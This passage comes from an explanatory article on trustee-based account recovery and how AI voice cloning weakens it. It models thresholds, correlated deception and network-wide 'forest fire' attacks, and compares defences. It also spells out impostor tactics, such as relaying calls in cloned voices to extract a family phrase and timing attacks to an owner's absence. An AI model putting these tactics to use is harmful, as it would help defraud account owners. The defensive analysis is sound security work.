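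In this example with invented numbers, Alice can regain access with the help of any four of her five trustees, or any two and a PIN. She remembers the PIN 70% of the time, and an impostor knows it 5% of the time. At a spoofing probability of 45%, the attacker succeeds 16% of the time and Alice 92%, compared with 41% and 94% when the rule was three of five and no PIN. Alice is too likely to forget the PIN to depend on it alone, but she can still get in without it if four trustees help.

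Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the binomial formula. They treat the threshold as a fraction τ = k/n and assume that the owner can reach it with probability 1 − aτ²/2 and the attacker with probability 1 − bτ²/2. If both can, each has an even chance of getting the money first. The owner's expected loss is then lowest at

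τ = √((b − a)/(ab)).

When b is large, the attacker's chance of success falls quickly as the threshold rises. With a = 1 and b = 2.5, the best fraction is 0.77, close to four of five. If better impersonation reduced b to 1.5, the best fraction would fall to 0.58, close to three of five. In this model, the best response to a stronger attacker is therefore a lower threshold, because a high one still locks owners out but does less to stop the attacker.

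The contradiction comes from the curves, which Ray and Saraswathi chose because they give a simple solution. At b = 1.5, the attacker has a 25% chance of success even when every signature is required, whereas five independent trustees who each had a 45% chance of giving in would all do so only 1.8% of the time. The curve therefore describes independent trustees badly, though it may work better if an impostor who fools one trustee usually fools the rest.

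### When the same clone fools everyone

An attacker who calls five trustees will probably use the same voice clone, story and stolen messages each time. The quality of the clone affects all five calls, so they are more likely to succeed or fail together. Gong and Wang call the independence of trustees a "natural assumption", and Eyal leaves correlated failures for future work.

Suppose that one impersonation in 18 is excellent and fools each trustee 90% of the time, while the other 17 fool nobody. On average, a trustee is still fooled 5% of the time, because 0.9/18 = 0.05. But an excellent impersonation fools at least three of five trustees 99% of the time, so the attacker's overall chance of success is 0.99/18, or about 5.5%. That is 48 times the 0.12% chance if each trustee were fooled independently 5% of the time.

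Raising or lowering the threshold makes little difference in this example. The attacker's chance of success is 5.6% with one of five trustees, 5.1% with four of five, and 3.3% with five of five. Each increase still requires Alice to reach another person, but it no longer adds much protection.

Real trustees probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that half of all impersonations are good and fool each trustee 80% of the time, while the other half fool each trustee 10% of the time. The average is 45%, as in the phone test. The attacker then fools at least three of five trustees 48% of the time, compared with 41% if the trustees were independent. For at least four of five, the figures are 37% and 13%. The independent model therefore mainly overstates how much a higher threshold would help.

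Nobody seems to have measured this correlation. It can't be calculated from the 2009 experiments, because Schechter and colleagues reported averages across owners, and each owner's trustees heard from only one impostor. A useful test would send the same clone to all of an owner's trustees and count how often it fooled three of them as well as how often it fooled one.

Trustees who talk to each other may expose the fraud, but contact can also help the impostor. If Alice's mother already believes the story, she may reassure Alice's brother when he asks her about it.

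### What an alarm adds

The binomial formula ignores what trustees do when they don't give a code. Some say nothing, while others call Alice. Schechter and colleagues took this into account by giving each approach three possible outcomes:

- c: the trustee gives the attacker a code, with probability Pc.
- d: the trustee ignores the request, with probability Pd.
- r: the trustee reports it to the owner, with probability 1 − Pc − Pd.

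They assumed that the attacker approaches the trustees one at a time and that a report ends the attack, because the owner can then stop the recovery. To get three codes from four trustees, the attacker needs one of these sequences:

ccc, dccc, cdcc, ccdc.

The first has probability Pc³ and each of the others Pc³Pd, so the total is

Pc³(1 + 3Pd).

For a threshold of two, the attacker can get both codes immediately (cc), after one silence (dcc, cdc) or after two (ddcc, dcdc, cddc). The total is

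Pc²(1 + 2Pd + 3Pd²).

The 2009 email experiment gives Pc = 4/89 and Pd = 33/89. With these values, the attacker succeeds 0.019% of the time against a threshold of three and 0.44% against a threshold of two. The paper prints the second figure as 0.46%, but the formula and inputs give 0.44%.

To estimate the effect of more persuasive impostors, we have to assume how the remaining trustees behave. The table assumes they report the request or stay silent in the same ratio as in the email test, 52 to 33. The phone test provides no such figures. "No alarm" is the binomial probability that none of four trustees reports the request.

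| Pc | Three codes, no alarm | Three codes, alarm | Two codes, no alarm | Two codes, alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (email test) | 0.035% | 0.019% | 1.1% | 0.44% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 18% | 7.6% |
| 45% | 24% | 15% | 61% | 32% |
| 80% | 82% | 63% | 97% | 75% |

With a threshold of three, the alarm cuts the attacker's chance of success by less than half, so it is weaker than it first appears. In this model, only trustees who refuse can raise the alarm, because those who believe the impostor say nothing. An attacker who needs three of four trustees can succeed only if at most one refuses, which leaves at most one person to raise it.

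In practice, the deceived trustees might mention the recovery to Alice if it takes long enough. Suppose that Alice has a week's waiting period, and each of the three deceived trustees independently has a 50% chance of saying something to her in that time, perhaps by asking whether she got back in. All three will stay silent only one time in eight, which would reduce the attacker's chance in the 45% row from 15% to about 2%.

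Chang and Tsay's *How to Evaluate Security and Reliability in Key Recovery Systems* relies more heavily on the owner being warned. In their scheme the attacker also needs a stolen backup file, which the owner can make useless by changing a key and the shares after a warning. They consider it implausible that an attacker could collect what is needed without making anyone suspicious. The email test partly supports this, because more than half of the trustees contacted the owner. But those trustees were reacting to a generic message, and the danger of a good clone is that it arouses less suspicion.

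Schechter and colleagues note that a service could also look for people requesting codes for accounts when they aren't trustees. Such requests suggest that an attacker is guessing who the trustees are and has persuaded the wrong people to ask for codes. This check depends less on a trustee's judgement than the calls to Alice do.

A threshold can also change over time. Schechter and colleagues expected a real service to require three codes at first and only two for a dormant account, such as one with no successful login for a week. With two codes, 18 of their 19 owners who reached anyone would have got back in. Ray and Saraswathi find that the threshold should usually fall over time, because owners gradually lose access to their keys, but that it should rise if attackers gain access much faster than owners lose it.

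By the formulas, lowering a dormant account's threshold from three codes to two makes an attacker 23 times as likely to succeed if trustees are fooled as often as they were by the 2009 email. If each trustee has a 45% chance of being fooled, the attacker's chance only about doubles, but it is already high with three codes. An attacker could also wait for a week when Alice is in hospital or travelling without her phone, when the lower threshold applies and she is least likely to hear an alarm.

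### Forest fires

A chance of 0.12% is small for Alice but not for a service with millions of customers. An attacker who tries a million accounts, each with five independent trustees, can expect to capture about 1,160. The attacker may then use each captured account in the next attack, because its owner is probably a trustee for someone else.

Gong and Wang modelled this process in 2014 and called it a forest fire attack. It starts with "seed" accounts that the attacker has already captured, for example through phishing or leaked passwords. The attacker goes through the remaining accounts in rounds. When it is Alice's turn, the attacker requests recovery of her account and tries to collect the codes from her trustees. If the attacker already controls her brother's account, the attacker is certain to get his code. Otherwise, the attacker sends him a message in Alice's name and hopes he replies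 with the code.

If c is the probability that the attacker already controls a trustee's account, the chance of getting that trustee's code is

c + s(1 − c).

The model combines these chances for all five trustees to find the probability that at least three codes reach the attacker. This probability becomes Alice's value of c when the attacker moves on to people who chose her as a trustee.

Gong and Wang ran the model for ten rounds on data from three social networks. They assumed that everyone with at least ten friends used the recovery scheme, which they call the worst case. Each of these users had five trustees and needed three codes, and the spoofing probability was 5%. In the most damaging scenario they describe, users chose as trustees the friends with whom they had the most friends in common, and the attacker started with the 1,000 people who were trustees for the most accounts.

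| Network | All users | Users of the scheme | Captured from 1,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | 1.6 million | 233,000 | about 190,000 |
| Google+ | 10.2 million | 3.1 million | about 660,000 |
| Twitter | 21.3 million | 4.5 million | about 3.76 million |

The attacker captured more than 80% of the scheme's users on Flickr and Twitter, and about 21% on Google+. Most of the damage came from captured accounts rather than deceived friends. On Flickr, removing the spoofed messages reduced the number of captured accounts by only 20% to 25% in some scenarios. A service could therefore lose most of its accounts to this attack even if its trustees never fell for an impostor.

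Popular trustees help an attack spread from account to account. If 500 people choose the same friend, an attacker who captures that friend's account gets one code for each of them. Gong and Wang tested a rule under which the service assigns each user the friends who currently are trustees for the fewest people. On Twitter this reduced the number of captured accounts by a factor of 53, to about 71,000. On Flickr it also tripled the number of messages that an attacker starting from the most popular trustees had to send.

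The rule has a drawback that the model doesn't measure. The service chooses the trustees, so Alice might end up with a distant acquaintance because her brother is already helping enough people. The acquaintance may know her voice less well and be harder to reach. A cap on how many people each trustee can help leaves her more choice. Google's cap of 25 accounts per contact is loose, since trustees in Gong and Wang's model would help about five people on average if they all used the scheme too.

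With the rule for spreading trustees in place, requiring four codes instead of three cut the number of captured accounts by about a factor of ten. Requiring five made little further difference. Gong and Wang therefore recommended a threshold of four. Their model measures usability only indirectly, so it doesn't include the fall from 94% to 74% in Alice's own chance of recovery.

They also found that fast recovery reduced the total. When owners got back 40% of the captured accounts in each round, it fell by about a factor of ten.

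### The point where the fire runs away

Gong and Wang raised the spoofing probability from 5% with the spreading rule still on. The number of captured accounts rose sharply at around 20%, and above about 30% the attacker captured the accounts of almost everyone who used the scheme. The 45% from the 2009 phone test is well above both figures, although those callers knew the owners personally and could not have called millions of people.

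A simpler calculation, not taken from their paper, shows why there is a jump. Imagine a very large network in which everyone has five randomly chosen trustees and needs three codes. Let x be the share of accounts the attacker has captured. A trustee gives up a code if their own account is among those, or if they are one of the people who would believe the impostor. The probability of this is s + (1 − s)x. The share of accounts that the attacker can capture in the next round is the chance that at least three of five trustees give up a code. The process settles when this equals the current share:

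x = P[Bin(5, s + (1 − s)x) ≥ 3].

"Bin" stands for the binomial distribution, and the calculation is the same as for a single account. If no accounts are captured at the start and s is 15%, the first round captures 2.7% of accounts. Those accounts make the next round slightly easier, so the captured share rises to 3.9%, then 4.6%. Each increase is smaller than the last, and the share settles near 6%.

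At s = 20%, the first round captures 5.8% of accounts, and the next four bring the total to 10%, 14%, 18% and 22%. By then, each group of newly captured accounts lets the attacker capture a larger group. The total reaches 86% after ten rounds and 99% after eleven. Raising the spoofing probability by five percentage points has increased the loss from one account in 17 to nearly all of them.

The tipping point in this simple network is a spoofing probability of about 17%. Requiring two codes of five would lower it to about 3%, which is below the success rate of the 2009 email. Requiring four would raise it to about 40%. This is a much stronger reason to require a fourth code than the calculation for a single account gives, but even four codes would not contain an attacker who fools 45% of trustees.

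Real friendships form clusters, so the exact numbers will differ. The attack may spread through one group of friends but have trouble reaching the next. Gong and Wang suggest using this by arranging trustees in separate communities, but they did not test the idea.

Their model also exaggerates because it treats every round as a fresh attempt, so a trustee who has refused nine times is as likely to give in the tenth time as the first. This probably explains why they found thousands of captured accounts on Flickr, and tens of thousands on the other two networks, even without seeds. Ten independent attempts with a 0.12% chance each would alone capture about 2,700 accounts on Flickr, 36,000 on Google+ and 52,000 on Twitter. The simple calculation above still has a tipping point, even though it doesn't allow new attempts on a trustee who has refused.

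### What cheap calls change

Gong and Wang considered the attack inexpensive because a criminal with a network of hijacked computers could send billions of messages a day. Persuasive phone calls, however, used to need a human caller. Calling five trustees for each of the 4.5 million users in the Twitter data, at five minutes a call, would take 1.9 million hours, or more than 900 years of full-time work for one person. Software that held 10,000 calls at once could make them all in eight days.

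Muncaster (2026), in *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*, reports a warning from the company Human Security that AI is also making it much easier to run scam phone farms, collections of phones that criminals can use together to make such calls. In a forest fire attack, each captured account may also contain voice messages and videos of the friends whose accounts the attacker wants next, and the attacker could use these recordings to clone their voices.

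When calls are cheap, it is also less safe to assume that an impostor approaches each trustee only once. Suppose the attacker can call each of Alice's five trustees three times, with a different story each time and a 5% chance of success per call. The chance of fooling a given trustee rises to 14%, and the chance of fooling at least three of the five rises from 0.12% to 2.3%. These figures assume that a failed call doesn't make the trustee more careful. It probably would, but a call that ends in a bad connection may not.

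The formulas assume that a report reaches Alice before the attacker's next call. An AI system can get around the alarm by calling all four trustees at once. If recovery takes effect immediately, the attacker may collect enough codes before a suspicious trustee reaches Alice. At Pc = 45% and a threshold of three, the attacker's chance then rises from 15% to the 24% in the "no alarm" column.

A waiting period reverses this advantage. The attacker has contacted all four trustees, including one whose code may not have been needed, and any of them can report the call before recovery takes effect. The attacker succeeds only if at least three trustees give a code and none reports the call, which has a probability of Pc⁴ + 4Pc³Pd, or about 12%. If no alarm forces the attacker to hurry, stopping after the third code works slightly more often than calling everyone.

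A mass attack has a similar weakness, because millions of calls are hard to hide. Gong and Wang point out that requests from one trustee for many people's codes within a short time may be a sign of an attack. A service could slow the attack by limiting how many codes each person can request per hour, and it could warn the affected account owners. The model includes no such response. A company that noticed a sudden rise in recoveries could also suspend them for everyone until it understood the cause. With a blockchain wallet program, this is possible only if the designers gave someone the power to suspend recoveries.

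The attack also can't spread from one account to another unless capturing an account gives the attacker its owner's powers as a trustee. If Alice's brother approves recoveries with a separate key that stays on his phone, an attacker who takes over his account still has to deceive him to get her recovery approved. In the simple network, that would remove the x from the right-hand side of the equation. At a spoofing probability of 20%, the attacker would capture 5.8% of accounts and no more.

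## Which checks still work when a voice, a face and shared memories can be faked?

Suppose an attacker has a perfect clone of Alice's voice that can reply without a noticeable pause. The attacker starts a recovery of Alice's account, then calls her brother from an unknown number. Posing as Alice, the attacker says that someone has stolen her phone and asks him to approve the recovery. The attacker knows everything about Alice that is public or has leaked from companies, but doesn't have her phone or private messages.

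Listening to the voice no longer helps. A check can still stop this attacker if it depends on something a clone doesn't provide, such as Alice's phone number, a secret or her physical presence. A check can also work if it gives the real Alice time to object.

### Calling back

The simplest check is for Alice's brother to hang up and call her on the number he already has. An attacker can make her number appear on an incoming call, but the brother's call goes to whichever phone has that number. If Alice answers, the attack fails. To keep her from answering, the attacker would need to steal her phone, divert her calls or persuade the phone company to move her number.

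Callbacks have stopped some scams. IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Woman Heard Daughter Sobbing 'Mom' on the Phone* (2026) describes a woman who avoided losing $25,000 to a cloned voice by calling her daughter directly. Callbacks work less well for account recovery because the caller claims to have lost the phone, so an unanswered callback doesn't show that the request is fake.

Alice's brother should therefore treat an unanswered call as no evidence and try her partner, her office or a neighbour. For *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025), LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues held focus groups with 37 residents of an independent living facility. One participant said they would ask the caller who else in the family knew about the emergency, then phone that person. The brother would be safer choosing whom to phone himself, since the caller could name someone they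 have already fooled.

Calling back protects much less if trustees go ahead when nobody answers. Suppose an attacker impersonating Alice needs approval from three of her five trustees, and each has a 45% chance of believing the caller. All five call Alice back but go ahead if she doesn't pick up, and she answers 80% of the time. If she is on a plane, none of them can reach her, and the attacker has a 41% chance of success. The attacker's overall chance is therefore about 8% (20% of 41%), and it returns to 41% if the attacker knows when she is flying. Cutting each trustee's 45% to 9% would give an overall chance of only 0.6%, but that wrongly treats the missed calls as independent.

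No published test seems to have measured how often people call back after hearing a cloned voice. In the 2009 email test, 58% of trustees contacted the account owner, but someone who believes he has just spoken to his sister has less reason to call her.

### Meeting in person

Meeting in person stops this attacker unless they can send someone who could pass for Alice in front of her brother, or force Alice to go. It also removes the advantage of automation, because software can phone thousands of people at once but can't visit them.

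Requiring in-person meetings makes recovery harder for honest owners. Buterin's advice to choose guardians in different cities or countries reduces the risk of losing several at once, but could mean that Alice has to take three flights to recover her wallet. A compromise would be to require a meeting with only one of the three guardians. An attacker who had fooled the other two by phone still couldn't recover the wallet without meeting the third in person.

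The software has to enforce the in-person meeting, for example with a scan between the two phones. Microsoft's 2009 prototype made some trustees promise to hand over the code in person but did not enforce it, and a trustee who believes the caller is the account holder may see no harm in breaking that promise.

### Asking about a shared memory

After the $25 million video-call fraud in early 2024, Buterin (2024), in *Vitalik's new article*, argued that people who know each other should ask each other security questions. A good question has an answer that both people should remember, that is hard to guess, and that isn't online or in a hacked database. He suggests asking what the other person ate at your last dinner together, or what they thought of a film. He prefers small details because outsiders are less likely to come across them. If the person claims to have forgotten, he recommends asking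 three more questions.

A bank can only check answers against its records, which thieves can steal, but two friends can draw these questions from years of conversation.

Buterin wants guardians to ask such a question before every approval. Writing on Reddit as vbuterin, he describes an attacker who breaks into the owner's chat account, works out from the messages who the guardians are, and asks each of them to confirm a transaction. Guardians who just say yes would give the attacker the money. He accepts a voice or video call instead, but suggests combining it with a question because deepfakes have made calls weaker evidence.

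Questions have exposed real impostors. According to TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’*, a Ferrari executive in 2024 grew suspicious of a caller posing as the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and asked which book Vigna had recently recommended. The caller couldn't answer. A participant in the study by LaRubbio and colleagues told a caller claiming to be her grandson that she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up. But that caller had evidently done no research, and anyone who had cloned a grandson's voice would know his name.

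The attacker calling Alice's brother is better prepared. Buterin warns that if one guest posts a photo of a dinner, a language model may be able to identify the restaurant during the call. A joke someone told at the table is safer to ask about.

An attacker who also has Alice's messages, as in Buterin's scenario of a hacked chat account, might find in them the answer to the question Buterin suggests, about the food at the last meeting. Alice's brother would have to think of a question about something the two of them never wrote down, while his sister seemed to be in trouble.

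Asking more questions may not help much, because an impostor who has Alice's messages may be able to answer all of them, while one who doesn't may fail at the first. Three questions would stop seven out of eight impostors if an impostor had a 50% chance of answering each one, independent of the others.

### A phrase agreed in advance

A random phrase doesn't appear in old messages unless someone writes it there. Suppose that Alice and her brother pick two words by rolling dice, using a list of 7,776 words. Lists of this length are common because five dice can land in 6⁵ = 7,776 ways. The number of possible phrases is

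7,776 × 7,776 = 60,466,176.

An impostor with one guess has about a one in 60 million chance of guessing correctly, however well they have researched Alice. If a question about a shared memory has 20 equally plausible answers, six such questions give about the same protection, since 20⁶ is 64 million. Real answers are easier to guess because some are much more common than others, as with what people eat for dinner.

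As with Apple's six-digit codes, something this short is safe only because guesses are limited. Her brother can hang up after one wrong answer.

Many families would choose something more memorable, such as the dog's name, and lose most of this protection. The National Cybersecurity Alliance advises against pet names and birthdays. It recommends sharing the phrase in person or through an encrypted channel, and changing it if anyone posts a hint online. It also says people can store the phrase in a password manager, but this is risky for account recovery because Alice may be unable to open the password manager when she needs the phrase, and an intruder who gets in can read it.

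In a March 2026 survey of 1,500 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Austria and Switzerland, Malwarebytes' *2026 AI Scams* (2026) found that only 18% had created a family code word, although 81% worried about someone stealing their family's likeness. Malwarebytes sells protection against scams, so it has an interest in reporting widespread worry, but no obvious interest in reporting that few people have code words. One participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* said her family adopted code words after older people she knew received fake emergency calls.

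No published study seems to have tested whether people remember to ask for the phrase, or can recall it years later. Participants in the 2025 focus groups considered shared knowledge a strong defence, but LaRubbio and colleagues point out that it works only if people find the call suspicious. A perfect clone gives them little reason to suspect it. The recovery app should therefore tell the trustee to ask for the phrase every time.

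Stress may also make people forget. Gutmann (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, complains that emergency systems often expect people under stress to get a complicated procedure right on the first try. He was replying to the cryptographer Jon Callas, who had criticised duress codes, secret signals that someone is acting under threat, because people are most likely to make mistakes under duress, especially with a code they have never practised. Buterin, however, recommends agreeing on a duress word. Alice and her brother could satisfy both men by practising the word, perhaps during the yearly test that Buterin wants for guardians.

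### Coaxing the phrase out of someone

An impostor who can't guess the phrase can ask for it:

1. The attacker calls Alice in her brother's cloned voice: "Someone just rang me pretending to be you. What's our phrase, so I know it's really you now?"
2. Alice is pleased that he is being careful, and tells him.
3. The attacker calls her brother in Alice's voice, says that her phone has been stolen, and gives the phrase before he asks for it.

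The phrase has now made the impostor more convincing. An attacker could also call Alice and her brother at the same time. When her brother asks about a film, the attacker asks Alice the same question in his voice, then gives him her answer in her voice. This works even if nobody ever wrote the memory down, as long as Alice is willing to talk.

The person asking for help should call a number they already know and then say the phrase. Nobody should say it on a call they received, however familiar the voice. This rule lets Alice identify herself from a borrowed phone and prevents someone impersonating her brother from getting the phrase by calling her.

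Each trustee also needs a different phrase. If the whole family shares one, an attacker who coaxes it from Alice's mother can use it on Alice's brother. With separate phrases, an attacker who needs three trustees has to obtain three phrases. Alice and a trustee should replace their phrase after any real recovery or suspicious call.

### Software that listens for fakes

Alice's brother could let a program analyse the call and judge it for him. Technical expertise alone wouldn't help him much. In a listening game run by Müller and Choong, players who rated themselves as IT experts were right about 72% of the time, compared with about 67% for everyone else.

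Detection software can do much better on clean recordings. The program in *Multi-Task Transformer for Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection via Formant Modeling* (2026) had an equal error rate of 4.4%, meaning that at one setting it accepted 4.4% of fakes and rejected 4.4% of real voices. But phone calls compress speech, which removes some of the traces that detectors look for. The error rate rose to 34.2% with AMR, a compression method used in mobile calls, and to 28.2% with Opus, which is common in internet calls.

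Suppose Alice's trustees relied on a detector with a 34.2% error rate. The attacker uses the same clone on every call, so the detector might accept it every time or never. On that assumption, the attacker's chance of fooling three of five trustees falls from 41% to 14%. But the detector may also reject Alice's real voice on every call, which cuts her chance of recovery from 94% to 62%. An attacker with the same detector could also test clones beforehand and use one that passes.

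Newer methods may be more reliable over the phone. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) examined 36 measurements of a recording and found that only four differed greatly between real and fake speech. All four describe the first formant, the lowest resonance of the speaker's vocal tract. A detector using these four had nearly the same error rate, though not necessarily a low one, across seven phone and compression conditions, while one using all 36 became unreliable on narrow-bandwidth calls.

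Detectors may also miss voices cloned with new software. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites research in which detectors that were 99% accurate on a standard test had error rates above 50% on unfamiliar data. Most detectors analyse a complete recording, but Alice's brother needs a warning before he reads out the code.

Another approach is to ask the caller to do something that is hard to fake. *PITCH* (2024) proposes spoken challenges, such as asking a suspicious caller to sound happy, to bring out flaws that a detector can pick up. This request would be awkward if the caller really were a sister who had just been robbed. It may also be less useful now, since AI scam callers in a 2026 test already sounded emotional.

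*Not All Challenges Are Equal* tested random gestures, such as turning the head, smiling and covering part of the face, as a way to detect face swaps on video. When people sat still, the detector gave a face swap a more suspicious score than a genuine session 88% of the time. Averaging over several gestures raised this to 99%. The complete system accepted 2 of 72 attacks and rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions. The test had only six volunteers.

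Having people cover part of their face with a hand is a popular check, but it made swaps harder to detect with one of the two programs, which has a feature that keeps a hand visible in front of the swapped face. The attackers also took about a second longer per gesture, which software can measure but Alice's brother would probably put down to a bad connection. The study did not test whether people like him could spot the fake themselves, so it doesn't support asking a caller to wave.

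### What a code read aloud proves

A recovery code can connect two devices securely without identifying the person who reads it out. In Ink & Switch's prototype messaging system, *Backchannel*, two people connect by sharing a one-time code. Like Apple, it uses password-authenticated key exchange. The resulting key proves that someone passed the code between the two devices outside the app at a particular moment, so the devices belong to the same conversation. As with Apple's codes, an attacker who has fooled the trustee gets a connection as secure as Alice's would be.

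Backchannel's codes expire after a minute. Test users often misheard or misspelled codes made of words, and many preferred numbers.

Messaging apps have a similar check. Buterin recommends learning to use Signal's safety numbers, which two people can compare to make sure nobody is intercepting their messages. They don't help much in a recovery, because the safety number Alice shares with her brother changes when she sets up Signal on a new phone without her old data. He would see a change whether the new phone belonged to her or to an impostor.

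*CallShield* (2026) verifies a call with a key that the two phones agreed on earlier. One phone sends a new random number through the call audio, and the other uses the key to calculate the correct reply. A perfect clone can't do this without the key, and a recording of an earlier reply is useless because the number is different each time. This would expose a fake brother who calls Alice to coax out her phrase. But if Alice has lost her phone, she has probably lost the key too, in which case the check can't distinguish her from an impostor.

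Buterin also objects to a proposal from some people in the cryptocurrency world that Alice prove her identity by signing a message with a key or a "proof of humanity" profile. Guardians exist partly to catch someone who has stolen Alice's keys, so if they approve whatever her key signs, the thief needs only that one key.

A personhood credential lets someone prove online that they are a real person without revealing who they are, and each issuer should give each person only one. Requiring one for every recovery request would make it harder for software to attack a million accounts at once. But the caller posing as Alice could use their own credential or pay someone for theirs. The credential would prove that a human was behind the request, but Alice's brother needs to know whether that human is Alice. There seems to be no published test of these credentials in account recovery.

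### A second secret held elsewhere

A service can also require a secret that no trustee has. Apple requires a device passcode while the account is in use, and Bitkey requires a backup in the owner's cloud account. An attacker who fools all five of Alice's trustees would still have to steal the secret or trick Alice into revealing it.

Better imitation helps an attacker trick someone into revealing a secret, but it doesn't help the attacker steal one. Someone posing as Alice's brother can ask her for a PIN, but can't talk her into reading out a long key that she has never seen and that is stored in a bank's safe. Alice can also lose access to the key, so it should be stored where a fire or theft that takes her phone wouldn't take the key too.

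### When a waiting period works

A waiting period with a veto doesn't require anyone to recognise the impostor. Alice only has to know that she didn't start the recovery. Let P be the chance that the attacker gets enough approvals, and v the chance that Alice cancels in time. The attack then succeeds with probability

P(1 − v).

A better clone raises P, but even an impostor who fools every trustee succeeds only if Alice doesn't cancel.

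Suppose Alice is reachable 95% of the time during the wait, and there is a 90% chance that the attacker doesn't control her inbox. The service sends five emails, and she has a 50% chance of noticing each one, so she notices at least one 97% of the time. Multiplying 95%, 90% and 97% gives an 83% chance (v) that she stops the attack. An attacker with a 41% chance of fooling enough trustees then succeeds 7% of the time, and one who fools everyone succeeds 17% of the time.

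Notices on a second channel help much more than extra notices on the same one. Sending ten emails instead of five only reduces the 17% to 15%, because an attacker who controls the inbox can delete all ten. Adding five text messages reduces it to 7%, assuming a separate 10% chance that the attacker controls Alice's number.

Trustees can also add a delay themselves. Buterin suggests that signers agree in advance to wait a set number of hours or days before approving anything important. This works even if the software has no waiting period, but only if the trustees keep to the agreement when a crying caller begs them to hurry.

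### When a veto fails

With a veto, silence counts as consent, but Alice may be silent because she is in hospital, at sea or in prison. A seven-day wait gives no protection if an attacker starts the recovery on the first day of a two-week absence. The attacker may know when to start, because people announce their holidays online and say when they will be back.

Notices can also fail to arrive. Bitkey acknowledges that it can't confirm that text messages are delivered, so it encourages customers to add another channel. An attacker who controls the only channel can let the waiting period run out without Alice receiving a notice.

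An attacker can also use the veto. Bitkey warns that when a customer loses a phone or hardware device, an attacker who controls their email or text messages can cancel their recovery. The attacker can't take the money this way, but could keep the customer from reaching it and perhaps demand a payment to stop.

Some wallets let the old key cancel a recovery. This veto works best when Alice still has her key and no one else does, because she can cancel a recovery started by an impersonator. It is least useful when she really needs to recover her account. If she has lost the key, she can't cancel a fraudulent recovery, and if a thief has it, the thief can cancel her genuine one.

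Letting trustees cancel a recovery solves part of this, but an impostor can also use a cloned voice to get a genuine recovery cancelled. While the real Alice is recovering her wallet, the attacker could call her brother in her voice and say, "Someone is pretending to be me. Please cancel it." Her brother, who has also heard from the real Alice, can't tell the two callers apart by voice. Cancelling is usually the safer choice, because stopping a genuine recovery delays Alice, while completing a fraudulent one could let the attacker empty her wallet. But she then needs a way to settle the dispute that doesn't depend on a phone call. For example, the wallet could block all payments until she has met a majority of her trustees in person.

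### Warning the trustees, and hiding them

If Alice can't be reached, someone close to her may still know that the story is false. Her mother, for example, might know that Alice is in hospital and isn't setting up a new phone. A service can use this knowledge by alerting all five trustees as soon as a recovery starts. Microsoft's prototype did this once the first trustee had requested a code. If each trustee has an independent 30% chance of discovering the fraud and stopping the recovery in time, there is an 83% chance that at least one will.

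An attacker could send a fake alert, so the real one should contain no link and should tell trustees to contact Alice on a number they already have. Alerts also have to be rare, because about one in three people in the Malwarebytes survey had started ignoring security warnings altogether. An attacker could keep starting false recoveries until the trustees stopped paying attention, so the service needs to limit repeated requests.

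The service can alert each trustee without revealing who else received the warning, so trustees can stay hidden from each other, as Buterin advises.

Buterin has also proposed that guardians protect a separate "lockbox" program instead of the wallet, with the link between the two hidden until a recovery. Outsiders then couldn't find the guardians by looking up the wallet, and the guardians couldn't see how much money it held. He considered this fairly easy to build, but keeping the link secret after a recovery requires more advanced cryptography.

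Neither method hides that Alice is close to her brother. An attacker can guess her most likely trustees, read her messages for clues or, as with Apollo, use AI to call everyone she knows.

### The checks compared

The table assumes the attack from the beginning of this section, a live call to a trustee in Alice's perfectly cloned voice.

| Check | What it rests on | What the attacker still needs | Does better imitation weaken it? |
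|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a voice or face | The trustee's judgement | Nothing for voice, a good face swap for video | Yes |
| Detector during the call | Traces left by the software | A clone that passes | Yes |
| Calling back on a known number | Control of Alice's number | Her phone or number, or a trustee who gives in when nobody answers | Not if the trustee insists on reaching her |
| Meeting in person | Physical presence | A convincing double, or Alice under threat | No |
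| Question about a shared memory | Something nobody recorded | Her messages, or Alice on another line | Yes, as AI gets better at searching and relaying answers |
| Random phrase | A secret known to two people | To coax it from one of them | Only if someone says it on a call they received |
| Code read aloud | A link between two devices | To start a recovery or hear the code | It never identified the speaker |
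| Key shared by two phones | A key on Alice's phone | That key | No, but Alice may have lost it too |
| Personhood credential | One credential per person | Anyone's credential | No, but it doesn't identify Alice |
| Second secret held elsewhere | Something no trustee has | To steal it or trick Alice into revealing it | Only if Alice can be talked into revealing it |
| Waiting period with a veto | Alice hearing about it and being able to cancel | Her absence, or control of every notice channel | No, unless trustees can cancel on the strength of a call |
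| Alerts to all trustees | One of them discovering the fraud in time | All of them to believe the story or ignore the alert | Somewhat, because convinced trustees don't check |
| Hidden trustees | The attacker not knowing whom to call | A good guess, or calls to everyone | Yes, if AI makes the calls |

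## How do the alternatives to trusted people compare?

A recovery code that Alice printed and hid resists AI impersonation best, because nobody has to decide whether the person using it is Alice, but people lose these codes. Codes sent by text or email are easier for honest owners, and an attacker gets them by taking over a phone number or an inbox, not by sounding like Alice. Security questions are weak against attackers and also lock out many owners. Selfie checks and support staff depend on judging a face or a story, so AI weakens them much as it weakens trustees.

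| Method | What an attacker needs | How AI helps the attacker | How honest owners get stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustees | Enough people who believe the story | It imitates the owner | They can't reach enough trustees |
| Saved code | The code | Little, unless someone will read the code out | They lose it or never save it |
| Code by text or email | The owner's number or inbox | It writes more persuasive phishing messages | They have lost the phone or the inbox too |
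| Security questions | The answers | It finds them faster | They forget or misspell the answers |
| Document and selfie | A convincing document and a matching face | It can produce both | The software rejects them, or they have lost the document |
| Support staff | A plausible story and some personal details | It researches targets and can make many calls | Staff refuse, or can't decrypt the data |

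NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) lists four classes of recovery method in its authentication volume, SP 800-63B-4: saved recovery codes, issued recovery codes (sent to an address on file), recovery contacts and repeated identity proofing. Security questions aren't among them. A service can add its own method, such as a conversation with an employee, if it analyses the risk and documents its decision. The guidelines bind US federal agencies, but not Apple or Google.

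### Codes the owner saved

NIST requires a saved code to contain at least 64 random bits, which allows about 18 quintillion possible codes. The service must also limit guesses. It stores only a hash of the code, so a thief who copies its database can't read the code. Each code works once, and then the service issues a new one.

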